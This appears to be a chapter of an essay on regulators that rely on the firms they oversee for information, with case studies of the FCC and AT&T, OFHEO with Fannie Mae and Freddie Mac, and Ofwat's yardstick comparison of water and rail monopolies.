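AT&T's next tariffs let customers connect outside equipment, but only through a protective connecting arrangement, a device they had to get from the telephone company. The tariffs also allowed only the telephone company to provide equipment that sent control signals to the network. The FCC noted in 1969 that this included the ordinary dial telephone. Objectors asked the FCC to reject or investigate the tariffs, but it let them take effect without a formal investigation.

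Some of the risks were real. AT&T cited hazardous voltages, excessive signal power, electrical imbalance on the line and faulty control signals. A badly insulated device could put a dangerous voltage on a wire that a repairer was handling. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the technical questions. In *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.*, the opinion that approved AT&T's break-up, Judge Harold Greene (1982) lists the panel among the experts who believed a protective arrangement was necessary. The panel's view was probably AT&T's best evidence, because it came from outside the company.

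The network needed protection, but who should supply it was a separate question. The government's evidence in the antitrust case indicated that AT&T had required protective devices for equipment that almost certainly could not harm the network, supplied them late, and over-engineered them, which raised their price. AT&T did not require them for identical equipment that it sold. It could reply that it maintained its own equipment, but a hazardous voltage is equally dangerous whoever sold the telephone.

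State regulators, many of whom opposed outside equipment, looked for evidence that it caused damage. Using data from AT&T, they studied 1,523 cases of trouble involving customers' own equipment and announced in April 1973 that this equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later, according to History of Computer Communications, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. A list of faults in customers' equipment proves little without the fault rate for the companies' equipment. The FCC still depended on AT&T for data, but it now interpreted the data itself.

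### Equipment registration

In June 1972 the FCC and state regulators opened a joint proceeding on how customers could connect equipment safely. It led to a registration programme, which the FCC adopted in orders in 1975 and 1976. The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) explains how the programme worked. A manufacturer registered a model, rather than each unit, by meeting the FCC's technical specifications. Customers could then connect that model directly, while unregistered equipment still needed a protective device. The rules also covered the telephone companies' equipment, although most of what they already had in use was exempt.

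The court upheld the programme and described the telephone companies' objections as an attempt to preserve their "private lawmaking authority" over other manufacturers. AT&T and the other companies still contributed to the rules by suggesting simplifications that, by their own estimate, cut the cost of registration by $250 million.

| Period | Who had to prove what | Who supplied the engineering |
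|---|---|---|
| Before 1956 | The inventor had to show that AT&T's ban was unreasonable | AT&T and the inventor, at an FCC hearing |
| 1957–68 | In law only harmful devices were excluded, but the inventor still had to challenge AT&T's tariff | AT&T, which defined the prohibited connections |
| After Carterfone | AT&T had to justify excluding a device, but customers had to use its protective equipment | AT&T designed the protection; the Academy panel reviewed the risks |
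| Registration | Every manufacturer had to show that new models met the same specifications | The FCC, with comments from AT&T and its competitors |

Greene found that the network kept working after registration replaced the protective devices, and that AT&T could not prove at trial that the change had done actual harm. This is good evidence that standards were enough to protect the network. It does not show that the FCC could safely have let people connect anything in 1956, because registration kept some dangerous equipment out. Greene also saw some merit in AT&T's complaint that the FCC had caused the delay. Certifying equipment was suggested as early as 1968, but the FCC did not ask for technical comments on its proposed standards until 1975.

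### Costs that only AT&T could see

The FCC had to judge whether AT&T's prices were reasonable, and later whether the company was using profits from its monopoly services to undercut rivals in competitive ones. Both judgments depended on AT&T's costs, which competitors couldn't check the way they could test a telephone.

The FCC concentrated on AT&T's rate of return, the percentage profit it could earn on its investment, but Johnson used round figures to show that most of what customers paid covered the company's costs. If the company has $40 billion of investment, a 7% return and $10 billion of annual costs, customers pay $12.8 billion. Raising the return by a tenth, to 7.7%, adds $0.28 billion, while inflating the costs by a tenth adds $1 billion. AT&T also bought much of its equipment from its subsidiary Western Electric, so it was partly setting its own costs.

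In 1965 the FCC promised to examine AT&T's costs and Western Electric's prices. In December 1971 it dropped the inquiry, explaining in *American Telephone & Telegraph Co., Charges for Domestic Telephone Service* (1971) that it did not have enough staff, and promised to resume when it could. Commissioner Robert Bartley called the decision an admission that the FCC lacked the minimum capability to do its most basic job, and blamed its budget. Johnson dissented, writing that "we have no one to blame but ourselves" and objecting that the FCC had never told Congress what the work would cost.

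Shared costs would have been difficult to divide even with more staff. Suppose a cable costs $100 million a year, and 80% of its traffic is ordinary calls, where AT&T has a monopoly, while 20% is a data service, where it has competitors. Dividing the cost by traffic assigns $20 million to the data service. But if carrying the data added only $5 million to the cost, AT&T could argue that any price above $5 million helps telephone customers. A rival that had to build its own cable would call that price predatory. Economists can defend either method, and only AT&T's engineers could say whether the added cost was really $5 million.

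An FCC inquiry into how to divide costs among AT&T's services was under way by January 1971 and still producing orders in December 1973. In 1979 GAO, Congress's auditor, doubted that the FCC could soon make effective use of a new accounting system meant to show the cost of each service. GAO's 1981 report, *Legislative and Regulatory Actions Needed To Deal With a Changing Domestic Telecommunications Industry*, found that the FCC had still paid little attention to telephone companies' investment costs and expenses.

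The antitrust trial also left unresolved whether long-distance callers subsidised local service. AT&T maintained that they did, and government witnesses testified that the subsidy ran the other way. By 1981 boxes of cost studies filled the corridor outside Greene's courtroom, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, but the parties settled before he could decide the question.

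### What the 1982 opinion found

The government had first tried to separate Western Electric from AT&T in 1949. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent the attorney general a letter, written by AT&T, warning that a separation would damage vital defence projects. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, but confined it to regulated communications and made it license its patents.

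The government sued again in 1974 and reached a settlement with AT&T in January 1982, which Judge Greene approved that August. Two former chiefs of the Common Carrier Bureau, Strassburg and Walter Hinchman, had testified that the FCC could not effectively enforce the law against AT&T and never had been able to. They blamed the agency's structure and budget, and the difficulty of getting information from the company. Former officials have a motive to blame their budgets, but the abandoned inquiry of 1971 supports their account. Greene concluded that the Bell System had been "neither effectively regulated nor fully subjected to true competition".

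He was reviewing a settlement and declined to make definitive findings about AT&T's conduct. He thought the government's case about Western Electric's sales was not especially strong. He also wrote that AT&T's managers had mostly been careful not to abuse their position, and he credited Bell Laboratories with research that benefited the whole economy. Weak regulation had not produced a bad telephone system, and many members of the public wrote to defend the company's excellent and affordable service.

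Greene considered having court-appointed officials police AT&T's behaviour, but thought this would re-create the Common Carrier Bureau inside the judiciary. The settlement instead made AT&T give up its local telephone companies and barred those companies from making equipment. The local companies would then have no reason to favour Western Electric, so the regulator would not have to detect such favouritism. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, partly because Greene accepted that their links with each other and with telephone service had helped research.

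### Competitors or more staff?

Competitors probably taught the FCC more about equipment than extra staff would have. Hush-A-Phone and Carter brought working devices that anyone could examine, and their complaints forced AT&T to defend specific claims of harm, much as theory predicts of rivals with different interests. Oil companies and retailers, which wanted better communications, also joined the case on Carter's side. A larger staff might have learned little beyond extra detail if it had kept relying on AT&T's engineers to say whether outside equipment was dangerous.

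But competitors' evidence mattered only when someone in authority was prepared to use it, as a court did for Hush-A-Phone and Strassburg did for Carter. The companies that objected to the protective devices had no success for years. A public agency also had to write the registration standards, because AT&T's competitors had their own reasons to play down risks.

Competitors could tell the FCC less about costs. In February 1972 the FCC suspended AT&T's price cuts on equipment for sending data over telephone lines and said it would consider independent suppliers' allegations about the cuts (FCC (1974) describes the order). The suppliers could point to a suspicious price, but they could not see what the equipment cost AT&T to provide. To find that out, the FCC needed accountants with access to the company's books.

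The new entrants also took up the accountants' time. When the FCC dropped its cost inquiry in 1971, it listed more pressing work, including applications from would-be long-distance competitors and the next steps after Carterfone. Nobody tested what the agency could do with a much larger staff. Congress funded more FCC staff in the 1990 and 1991 budgets, but none of the new posts went to on-site audits. GAO found that in September 1992 the FCC had 14 on-site auditors, enough to cover every area they were supposed to audit about once in 18 years.

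## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a supervisor weaker than the two firms it oversaw

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which Congress created in 1992, supervised only two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whereas the FCC regulated radio, television and many smaller telephone companies as well as AT&T. OFHEO could give the two firms its full attention and compare them with each other. Its successor still had to take control of both in September 2008.

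Fannie and Freddie bought home loans from banks and other lenders rather than making them, and the lenders could use the money to lend again. The two companies kept some of these loans as investments and bundled others into securities, which they sold with a guarantee to pay if the borrowers did not. Both had private shareholders, but investors expected the government to rescue them, as it had rescued Fannie in the early 1980s, and so lent to them at low interest rates. By 2006 their debts and guaranteed securities came to $4.3 trillion, more than the $4.0 trillion of federal debt held by the public, OFHEO's last director told the commission that investigated the financial crisis (Lockhart 2010, *Testimony of James B. Lockhart*).

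### What the 1992 law left out

Fannie's lobbyists helped shape the law that created its supervisor, OFHEO. The agency's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) describes the provisions that weakened it as a key political victory for the company. Only two firms shared the benefit of a weak regulator, so each had good reason to pay for lobbying, as Olson's theory would predict.

Congress wrote the firms' minimum capital into the statute. Capital is what a company owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before the company's lenders lose anything. Bank regulators could raise a bank's requirement as its business became riskier, but OFHEO could not change the basic percentages or the definition of capital.

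Congress voted on OFHEO's budget every year. In January 2000 a Fannie lobbyist listed keeping OFHEO in this process as one of the company's aims. Lockhart thought the arrangement had slowed the agency's early growth and might have contributed to the accounting scandals that followed. Even when money was less of a problem, temporary budget freezes at the start of each year made it nearly impossible to fill every post.

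OFHEO could not put a failed firm into receivership to wind it up. It could appoint itself conservator and run the firm, but it had no money to do so. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, calls this power impracticable for that reason. OFHEO could also go to court only through the Justice Department.

The law gave OFHEO substantial powers to inspect the firms, but Fannie tried to limit what the agency could learn. In 1997 the company objected when OFHEO staff presented research based on its data. It also repeatedly opposed OFHEO's use of outside consultants because, it said, they would see confidential information. OFHEO concluded that Fannie's managers wanted the agency to depend on the company for information and expertise so heavily that Fannie would essentially regulate itself. OFHEO was not a neutral judge, but the company's letters show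 that it opposed two obvious ways for a small agency to build independent knowledge.

Fannie could also use other agencies to resist OFHEO. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set the firms' targets for lending to lower-income households, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had an interest in their accounts. In 2001 one of Fannie's outside lawyers asked whether HUD might raise a legal objection to a capital rule that OFHEO had proposed. In 2004 Fannie's executives planned calls to the SEC to dispute OFHEO's authority over its accounts. Laffont and Martimort had argued that two regulators are harder to collude with than one, but Fannie could resist OFHEO without collusion if the agencies disagreed about who was in charge.

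### The capital arithmetic

The minimum was 2.5% for the loans and securities that a firm held and 0.45% for those it only guaranteed, as the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Existing Statutory Capital Requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2017) explains. For $100 billion of mortgages, this gives:

| What the firm does with $100 billion of mortgages | Minimum capital | Mortgages per dollar of capital |
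|---|---|---|
| Holds them all | $2.5 billion | $40 |
| Guarantees them all for other investors | $0.45 billion | $222 |
| Holds $27 billion and guarantees $73 billion | About $1 billion | About $100 |

The third row is close to what the two firms did. Together they held about $1.5 trillion of mortgages and guaranteed about $3.5 trillion more. The law therefore required roughly $37.5 billion of capital for the mortgages they held and $15.75 billion for the guarantees, or about $53 billion in all. That is about $94 of mortgages for every dollar of required capital, close to the 100 to 1 leverage that Lockhart criticised.

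The lower figure for guarantees had some logic, because a firm that holds a mortgage can lose money when interest rates change, whereas a firm that guarantees one loses money only if the borrower defaults. But the risk of default is the same in both cases, and 0.45% was very little capital to cover it. Suppose 2% of borrowers default and the firm loses 30% of each of their loans after selling the house. On $100 billion of guarantees it loses $600 million, which is more than the $450 million of capital it had to hold. Fees for the guarantees would cover part of the loss, but a bad year could still use up most of the capital.

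Holding mortgages required more capital but could be very profitable, because the firms borrowed cheaply. If a firm earned 0.4 percentage points more on its mortgages than it paid on its debt, $100 billion of mortgages would bring in $400 million a year. That is a 16% return on $2.5 billion of capital. If the law had required $5 billion, the return would have been about 8%, so shareholders had a lot to lose from a stricter rule.

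The 1992 law also called for a second test of how the firms would cope with ten years of bad economic conditions. OFHEO did not issue the rule for this test until 2001. Lockhart, who had helped found a risk management software company, thought the test's model was ineffective and outdated by the time he arrived in 2006.

### The accounting scandals

OFHEO's annual examinations had found both firms sound. In 2003, Freddie restated its earnings by $5 billion and paid a $125 million fine. HUD's inspector general found that OFHEO resolved to investigate accounting more aggressively after failing to uncover Freddie's irregularities (Peterson 2004, *Federal regulator turned tough after Freddie Mac scandal*).

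OFHEO had been poorly equipped to find them. By its own account, it set up a chief accountant's office only in fiscal year 2003 and staffed it the next year. It then began a special examination of Fannie. Accountants at Deloitte & Touche provided technical support, according to the covering memo of OFHEO's *Fannie Mae Special Examination* (2004). Over more than two years, the examination took in nearly 8 million pages of documents.

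In its final report in May 2006, OFHEO estimated that Fannie had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion, and accused senior managers of manipulating the accounts to hit profit targets that determined their bonuses. In 1998, for example, falling interest rates led many homeowners to repay their loans early, which left Fannie with $440 million of unexpected costs. If Fannie had recorded all of them, its profits would have been too low for senior managers to receive any bonus. After the year ended, the managers decided to record only $240 million. They also brought forward an adjustment planned for 1999, worth nearly $109 million after tax, and took a little more from a reserve. Fannie then reported earnings of $3.23 a share, exactly the figure that triggered the maximum bonus.

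Fannie's outside auditor, KPMG, objected to the $240 million figure at the time, and Fannie could produce no analysis to support it. So an accountant with access to the books could see the problem more than four years before OFHEO began its special examination. OFHEO's ignorance differed from the FAA's ignorance of MCAS or the FCC's ignorance of AT&T's costs because accounting rules are public, and OFHEO could hire people who understood them as well as Fannie did. It could also get a second opinion from the SEC, which agreed in December 2004 that Fannie had broken the rules and told it to restate its results.

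Having two firms also helped, because Freddie's scandal gave OFHEO a reason to look for the same faults at Fannie and gave Fannie's staff something to compare their own work with. In September 2003, a Fannie manager who had read a law firm's report on Freddie told the chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, that parts of it sounded familiar. The head of internal audit confirmed most of her concerns, but the company told her that its accounting was proper.

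### Fannie's campaign against the examination

In April 2004 Congress asked HUD's inspector general to investigate whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information about Fannie. It was the fourth such request in less than two years. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft of the request letter on Fannie's computers, dated almost two weeks before the final version. The company's chief lobbyist, Duane Duncan, admitted under oath that the request had come from Fannie. He said its senior managers had hoped the inspector general's report would discredit OFHEO's findings.

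Senator Kit Bond had made the request. National Mortgage News' *IG* reports that Bond also chaired the subcommittee in charge of OFHEO's budget and had inserted a condition that the agency spend at least 60% of its budget on supervision. OFHEO says that Fannie's staff helped to write this condition, which became the basis for the third investigation. HUD Office of Inspector General (2004) found that OFHEO had met the condition but could not adequately support its method of measuring this spending. The Senate's next bill raised the figure to 80%. Around September 2004, when OFHEO published its first findings on Fannie, the company's lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold $10 million from the agency until it had a new director.

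The inspector general nevertheless had serious criticisms of OFHEO's leaders over a letter of 24 February 2004 that faulted Fannie's accounting. Senator Kit Bond's *HUD IG Report Exposes OFHEO Attempt to Overstate Fannie Mae Problems* (2004) summarises the evidence. OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, and his deputy pushed staff to finish the letter before Fannie's chief executive, Franklin Raines, testified to Congress, so that Raines would face questions about it. Staff objected that the examination was not complete. OFHEO's public affairs consultant testified that Falcon told her to give the letter to the *Wall Street Journal*. Falcon denied this. The chief examiner, Wanda DeLeo, called Falcon's insistence on issuing the letter unethical and told investigators that "press timing seems to be the driving force for action".

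Bond had asked for the investigation and wanted to show that it was justified, so his summary probably gives the harshest reading. The report itself noted that the director appeared to have broad authority to release information about the agency's work. But several of the complaints came from OFHEO's own staff, so it's hard to dismiss them all as Fannie's propaganda.

Many people at the time took the report as a reason to doubt the accounting findings. Asset Securitization Report's *OFHEO in the hot seat* (2004) quotes JPMorgan analysts who thought the main dispute was a difference of opinion between auditors. The SEC sided with OFHEO within weeks. OFHEO's leaders may well have behaved badly towards a company whose accounts were wrong. A regulator with a secure budget and a better reputation in Congress would have had less need for publicity, though this doesn't excuse leaking a letter.

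### "Adequately capitalized" in August 2008

The scandals gave OFHEO more power over the two firms than Congress had given it. In 2006 Fannie agreed to pay a $400 million fine, complete more than 80 corrective actions and stop increasing its mortgage holdings. OFHEO had no power to impose the same limit on Freddie, so Lockhart asked Freddie's board to accept one voluntarily, and the board agreed after an argument. Both firms also had to hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum. Lockhart believed that the limits on growth prevented tens of billions of dollars of further losses.

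However, these restrictions depended on the firms' accounting problems, and OFHEO had agreed to lift the limits on growth once the firms published their accounts on time. They did so in February 2008, and OFHEO lifted the limits as agreed, even though house prices were falling and the case for restraint was much stronger than it had been in 2006.

By then the government also needed the firms to keep buying mortgages. As other buyers left the market, the share of new mortgages passing through Fannie and Freddie rose from 37% in 2006 to 75% in the last quarter of 2007. Members of Congress pressed OFHEO to relax its restrictions, and the Treasury wanted the firms to support the housing market. Mudd, now Fannie's chief executive, understood how this affected his bargaining position. In March 2008 he wrote to a colleague that the outcome depended on whether the government came to need the firms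 more before they ran short of capital.

That month OFHEO cut the extra capital requirement from 30% to 20% in return for the firms' promise to raise new capital. Lockhart had called an earlier draft of the deal "perverse" because it contained no firm commitment, but OFHEO announced it almost unchanged. On the rough figures above, the cut reduced the two firms' combined requirement by about $5 billion. Fannie then raised $7.4 billion in new capital, but Freddie raised none.

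On 30 June 2008 both firms still met the legal minimum for capital, Fannie with $14.3 billion to spare and Freddie with $8.4 billion. They published these results in August, and Lockhart said publicly that both were legally "adequately capitalized". This was true, partly because the law counted expected tax savings as capital. A company that loses $10 billion, for example, may be able to deduct the loss from future profits and save $3.5 billion in tax at a rate of 35%. The law counted that whole saving, so the company's capital would fall by only $6.5 billion, even though it would save the tax only if it made profits again. The law also ignored some losses altogether, including $5 billion from Freddie's old hedges against changes in interest rates. If Freddie had valued everything at market prices, its debts would have exceeded its assets.

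On 6 September, with both boards' consent, the government took over the firms. The regulator then reclassified them as undercapitalized and backdated the change to 30 June. By the end of September they were $32.7 billion short of the minimum capital requirement. Their combined position had worsened by about $55 billion in three months.

### Would stronger powers have saved them?

Lockhart said it was impossible to know whether earlier reform would have prevented the crisis, but he was certain it would have reduced the damage. As the former head of OFHEO, he had an interest in blaming the law, although he also admitted that his agency had paid too little attention to default risk in his first year.

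Higher capital requirements would probably have helped most. Banks needed capital of about 4% against an ordinary home loan. At that rate, $5 trillion of mortgages would have meant $200 billion of capital instead of $53 billion. The firms lost $247 billion from July 2008 to the end of 2011, so the banks' standard would have covered most of the losses, but not all. The firms might also have lost less, because growth would have been less profitable. A high fixed requirement also works even if the regulator doesn't see the danger coming.

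Powers that require foresight might have achieved much less. The Office of Thrift Supervision could set capital requirements for the savings banks it oversaw and close them, yet it did not prevent the failure of Washington Mutual. That was the largest bank failure in American history, and it came in the same month as the takeover of Fannie and Freddie. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011), by a member of the crisis commission, attributes the irresponsible lending of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, partly to ineffective supervision. It blames the failures of Fannie and Freddie on policymakers' use of government power.

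Lockhart's evidence gives that view some support. HUD's targets eventually required 55% of the firms' mortgages to go to households with below-median incomes, which he considered a mistake and one of the main reasons the firms lowered their standards. But he also noted that the share of Fannie's new loans that went to people with low credit scores was 18% in both 2001 and 2007. The targets may have mattered more through the riskier securities that the firms bought from other companies, since those securities counted towards the targets.

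OFHEO would also have needed the will to use stronger powers against the government's wishes. In March 2008 it had the legal authority to keep the 30% requirement but chose to reduce it. Three-quarters of new mortgages depended on the two firms by then, so a tougher law might not have changed that decision. Such a law could have done more good in 2003 or 2004, when other buyers could still have replaced the two firms.

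### The 2008 reform and the firms' position in 2026

Congress finally passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act in July 2008, 38 days before the takeover. The Act replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which could raise capital requirements by regulation, put the firms into receivership, litigate for itself and set its own budget. The FHFA also took over HUD's role in setting the lending targets. It collected $424.8 million in revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, according to HousingWire.

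The FHFA chose conservatorship over receivership because it wanted the firms to keep operating. The more important provision, added late, let the Treasury fund them. Lockhart thought a conservatorship would have failed without it. The Treasury had put in $187.5 billion by the end of 2011, and the firms had paid it about $270.9 billion in dividends by June 2017.

The FHFA was still running both firms in 2026. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that they made a combined profit of about $25 billion in 2025 and ended the year with equity of about $179 billion. That was around three times what the 1992 formula required in 2008, but still well below the FHFA's new minimum. The agency also asked Congress for authority to examine the firms' outside suppliers, and *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that it asked for wider enforcement powers.

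In June, President Trump was still considering a sale of shares in the two firms, according to Wolak (2026) in *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*. By November, the push to return them to private control had fallen apart, Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*.

OFHEO had struggled to restrain two firms with powerful political allies. The FHFA controls the firms, but that control makes it harder for the agency to act as an independent check on what the government wants them to do. In January 2026, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing-Finance Reform* reported that Trump had directed the firms to buy $200 billion of mortgage securities. OFHEO had stopped this kind of growth in 2006. An outside supervisor could have asked whether two companies short of capital should take on the extra risk, but the FHFA was responsible for both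 running them and judging whether they were safe.

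## Water and rail in Britain: judging a monopoly by comparing it with others

OFHEO could compare Fannie Mae only with Freddie Mac, whereas Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, has always had more than a dozen companies to compare. The government privatised water there in 1989 and left each company with a monopoly in its own region, so households cannot switch supplier. But the companies do much the same work, so Ofwat can judge what one ought to spend from what the others spend. Economists call this yardstick competition. It lets a regulator set a firm's price without taking the firm's word for its costs, as long as there are other firms to compare it with.

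### How the yardstick works

A monopoly that recovers whatever it spends, as under a cost-plus contract, has little reason to reduce its costs. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that the regulator instead base each firm's price on the costs of other identical firms.

Suppose there are N regional monopolies, and company i spends cᵢ per customer. The regulator sets its price, pᵢ, at the average cost of the others:

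pᵢ = (sum of the other companies' costs) ÷ (N − 1)

The company earns pᵢ − cᵢ per customer. Its own cost does not appear in the formula for its price, so if it saves £1, its price stays the same and its profit rises by £1. With four companies, the prices work out as follows:

| Company's own cost | Price (average cost of the other three) | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £90.00 | −£10.00 |
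| £95 | £91.67 | −£3.33 |
| £90 | £93.33 | +£3.33 |
| £85 | £95.00 | +£10.00 |

The cheapest company receives £95 per customer and keeps £10. If it cuts its cost to £82, it still receives £95 and keeps £13. The other three companies' prices each fall by £1, because its cost counts for a third of their benchmark. Its own customers benefit only when the other companies cut their costs. The company losing £10 per customer has a strong incentive to do so.

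A company with a million customers gains £1 million a year from each £1 it cuts from its cost per customer, so it will spend up to £1 million a year to make that cut. The saving is worth the same amount to society, which is why Shleifer found that each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost reduction.

If there is only one company, the regulator has no other companies' costs to average and can only base the price on the company's own cost. The price then falls by £1 for every £1 the company saves, so the company has no incentive to save. A regulator can restore part of the incentive by fixing the price for several years. If the price is fixed for five years, a company that saves £3 per customer a year from the start keeps £15 per customer before the regulator lowers the price. A company that finds the same saving in the fifth year keeps only £3, and would do better to wait until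 the regulator has set the next price.

The result depends on the companies being alike. Suppose the company with a cost of £100 serves a hilly region, where pumping adds £12 per customer. On flat land it would spend £88, less than two of the others, yet it loses £10 under the formula. Shleifer showed that the regulator can correct for differences it can observe. Here it would raise the company's price by £12, giving the company a profit of £2. But the regulator has to know how much the hills add to costs. It can work this out if it has enough hilly and flat regions to compare. Otherwise it has to ask the company.

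The companies must also set their costs independently. A company that pads its costs raises only the others' prices, so it has no reason to do this alone. But if all four add £10, every price rises by £10. Japan's electricity companies and Sweden's distributors already had associations through which they could have agreed on something similar. Common ownership has a similar but milder effect. If one owner holds two of the four companies, both the same size, and saves £3 at one, the price at the other falls by £1, so the owner keeps only £2.

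Companies also have to report their costs honestly, and the regulator has to let an inefficient company lose money. If it rescues every company that can't cover its costs at the benchmark price, the others will learn that they don't need to control theirs.

### Ofwat's models

Ofwat sets price limits every five years. For routine operation and maintenance, it uses statistical models to estimate how companies' past spending varied with their size, the population density of their regions, the terrain and the complexity of the work. It then bases allowances on the efficiency of the best-performing quarter of companies. For new investment, it looks at each company's proposals and compares them where it can. Ofwat (2022) reported that it used comparisons to determine over 80% of costs, which account for about 70% of the prices customers pay.

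Companies can argue that their circumstances are unusual. In the 2024 price review, adjustments for such claims made up about 6.5% of routine spending, compared with less than 1% in 2019. These figures come from the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), the result of a government-commissioned inquiry led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Ofwat assessed a separate 14% of routine spending outside its main models.

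Comparison also helps Ofwat judge the quality of service. In early 2018, a thaw after severe cold left more than 200,000 customers without water for over four hours. Ofwat found that some companies had prepared well and others badly, and it made four of them submit externally audited plans for improvement. With one national company, it would have been much harder to tell whether the weather or poor management was to blame.

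### What a lost company is worth

At privatisation, ten companies provided both water and sewerage, and 29 smaller ones provided only water. Mergers have since removed most of the smaller ones. In 2015 the Competition and Markets Authority, which rules on British mergers, provisionally cleared the purchase of Bournemouth Water by Pennon, the owner of South West Water. It counted 17 companies that could still be compared and thought this was enough. By 2021 there were 16, and Pennon's purchases of Bristol Water that year and SES Water, south of London, in 2024 reduced the number to 14.

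Water mergers have their own legal test. The CMA must open an in-depth investigation unless it finds that the merger is unlikely to harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies, or that benefits to customers outweigh the harm. An ordinary merger inquiry is mostly about whether customers lose a choice of supplier. Water customers never had that choice, but they lose a source of information about their own supplier. Ofwat (2016) argued for caution because it thought the loss was likely to be permanent.

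How much one company is worth depends on how many are left. Suppose companies' costs typically differ by about £10 for reasons that have nothing to do with efficiency and that the regulator cannot observe. The average of the others then becomes a less reliable benchmark as companies disappear:

| Companies in the industry | Others to compare with | Typical error in the benchmark | Increase in error if one more disappears |
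|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | £2.50 | 3% |
| 10 | 9 | £3.33 | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | £5.77 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | £7.07 | 41% |
| 2 | 1 | £10.00 | No benchmark left |

The first row fits the evidence from the SES merger. Pennon's consultants, Oxera, estimated that losing any one company from a set of 17 would raise the models' standard error by 0 to 5%. A regulator can spare one company fairly easily if it has 17 to compare, but not if it has three.

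It also matters which company disappears. Ofwat thought the Bristol merger would make it harder to measure how population density affects costs, so its allowances would be too generous for some companies and too strict for others. Oxera argued that the merger would help customers, because Ofwat's models would give the industry a lower total allowance without Bristol as a separate company. Ofwat replied that a lower allowance is not necessarily a benefit if it is less accurate.

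The four-company example supports Ofwat on this point. If the £100 company drops out of the comparison, the other three companies' prices fall to £87.50, £90 and £92.50. Bills are lower, but none of the companies has become more efficient. Ofwat pointed out that removing almost any poor performer would count as a gain under Oxera's method.

The SES case was less clear. SES had spent far more than the models predicted, so some of them became more precise without it. But it had also performed well in many areas of service and helped set the standard for other companies. In its 2024 opinion, Ofwat found that between 50% and 60% of the models' predictions for individual companies would become less precise without SES. Ofwat has an interest in keeping companies to compare, and Pennon had an interest in buying them. Outsiders can't fully check either side's calculations because the published opinions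 leave out many of the figures.

The test has not stopped companies from merging. In the Bristol case, the CMA accepted undertakings from Pennon in 2022 instead of opening an in-depth investigation.

### Scottish Water: a borrowed yardstick

In 2002 Scotland chose to merge three regional water authorities into one publicly owned company, Scottish Water, even though this left no other Scottish company to compare it with. The Scottish regulator compared it with the companies in England and Wales and found its costs much higher. Scottish Water then cut its operating costs by roughly 40% in about four years, although part of the saving probably came from the merger. According to the Independent Water Commission, the regulator still uses those companies to check Scottish Water's efficiency.

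Shleifer's incentive does not explain this improvement very well, because Scottish Water has no private shareholders who would keep the profit it made by beating a benchmark. The comparison probably helped more simply, by giving the regulator and the public a reason to reject the company's view of what its work had to cost. A comparator can therefore be useful to the regulator of a single firm even when the firm's profit isn't tied to it.

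But a benchmark taken from other companies can also be wrong. Scotland later estimated what it would cost to replace its water assets and found that planned investment met only 40% of the need. Comparing Scottish Water's spending with England's could not have revealed this shortfall if English companies were also spending too little.

Scotland also uses information from customers, which doesn't require comparators. Under its "negotiated settlement" approach, the regulator sets a framework within which Scottish Water agrees priorities and bills with a body that represents customers. Customers can say whether they would pay more for fewer interruptions, but not how much a treatment plant should cost.

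### Railtrack and Network Rail: no close neighbour

Railtrack, which the government sold to private investors in 1996, owned nearly all of Britain's railway track and signals. No other company resembled it as closely as England's water companies resembled Scottish Water. Its regulator could compare it with foreign railways, compare its regions with each other, or ask engineers what the work should cost.

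A comparison of costs was unlikely to reveal the most serious problem. On 17 October 2000, a rail cracked by metal fatigue broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack did not know well enough which other rails were in a similar state, so it imposed hundreds of speed restrictions, which disrupted the network for months. It had left maintenance to contractors and lacked a reliable record of the condition of its track, so the regulator couldn't have learned that condition just by demanding Railtrack's files. A railway that renews too little track also looks efficient in a comparison of spending, at least until the track fails.

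In October 2001 the government obtained a court order that put Railtrack into administration, and a new company without shareholders, Network Rail, took over the following year. The trains kept running throughout. The government was able to remove a monopolist whose services the country needed because it could replace the company while keeping the track and most of the staff.

Each of the three substitutes for a domestic comparator had a different weakness. One was to compare parts of the same company. In 2004 the economists John Kennedy and Andrew Smith compared Railtrack's seven regional zones and concluded that it could make significant savings by applying its own best practice everywhere. Zones of one company are easy to compare because they share the same laws and accounting rules, but they also share a head office, so the comparison can't reveal a bad policy that applies to all seven.

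Engineering studies can reveal such a policy because they start from the work that needs doing rather than from what any company has spent. In 2003 the regulator used consultants' studies to decide that Network Rail could reduce the cost of running, maintaining and renewing the network by about 31% over five years. Network Rail achieved about 27%. This suggests that the target was demanding but roughly right, though a company that expects the regulator to take back its savings may stop cutting costs once it gets close to the target. These studies also rely heavily on the company's records, which was a difficulty after Hatfield.

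For its 2008 review, the regulator compared Network Rail with other European railways and estimated that it was more than a third less efficient than the best of them. Network Rail disputed whether the figures were comparable. Such comparisons can mislead because railways renew their track at different times. Suppose two railways of the same size each need to renew 25 miles of track in a normal year, at £1 million a mile. If one is catching up after years of neglect and renews 40 miles, while the other is putting work off and renews 15, the first spends £40 million and the second £15 million. The first looks far less efficient, although both pay the same price per mile. A regulator can adjust for this only if it knows how much track each railway should be renewing, and it needs engineers to judge that.

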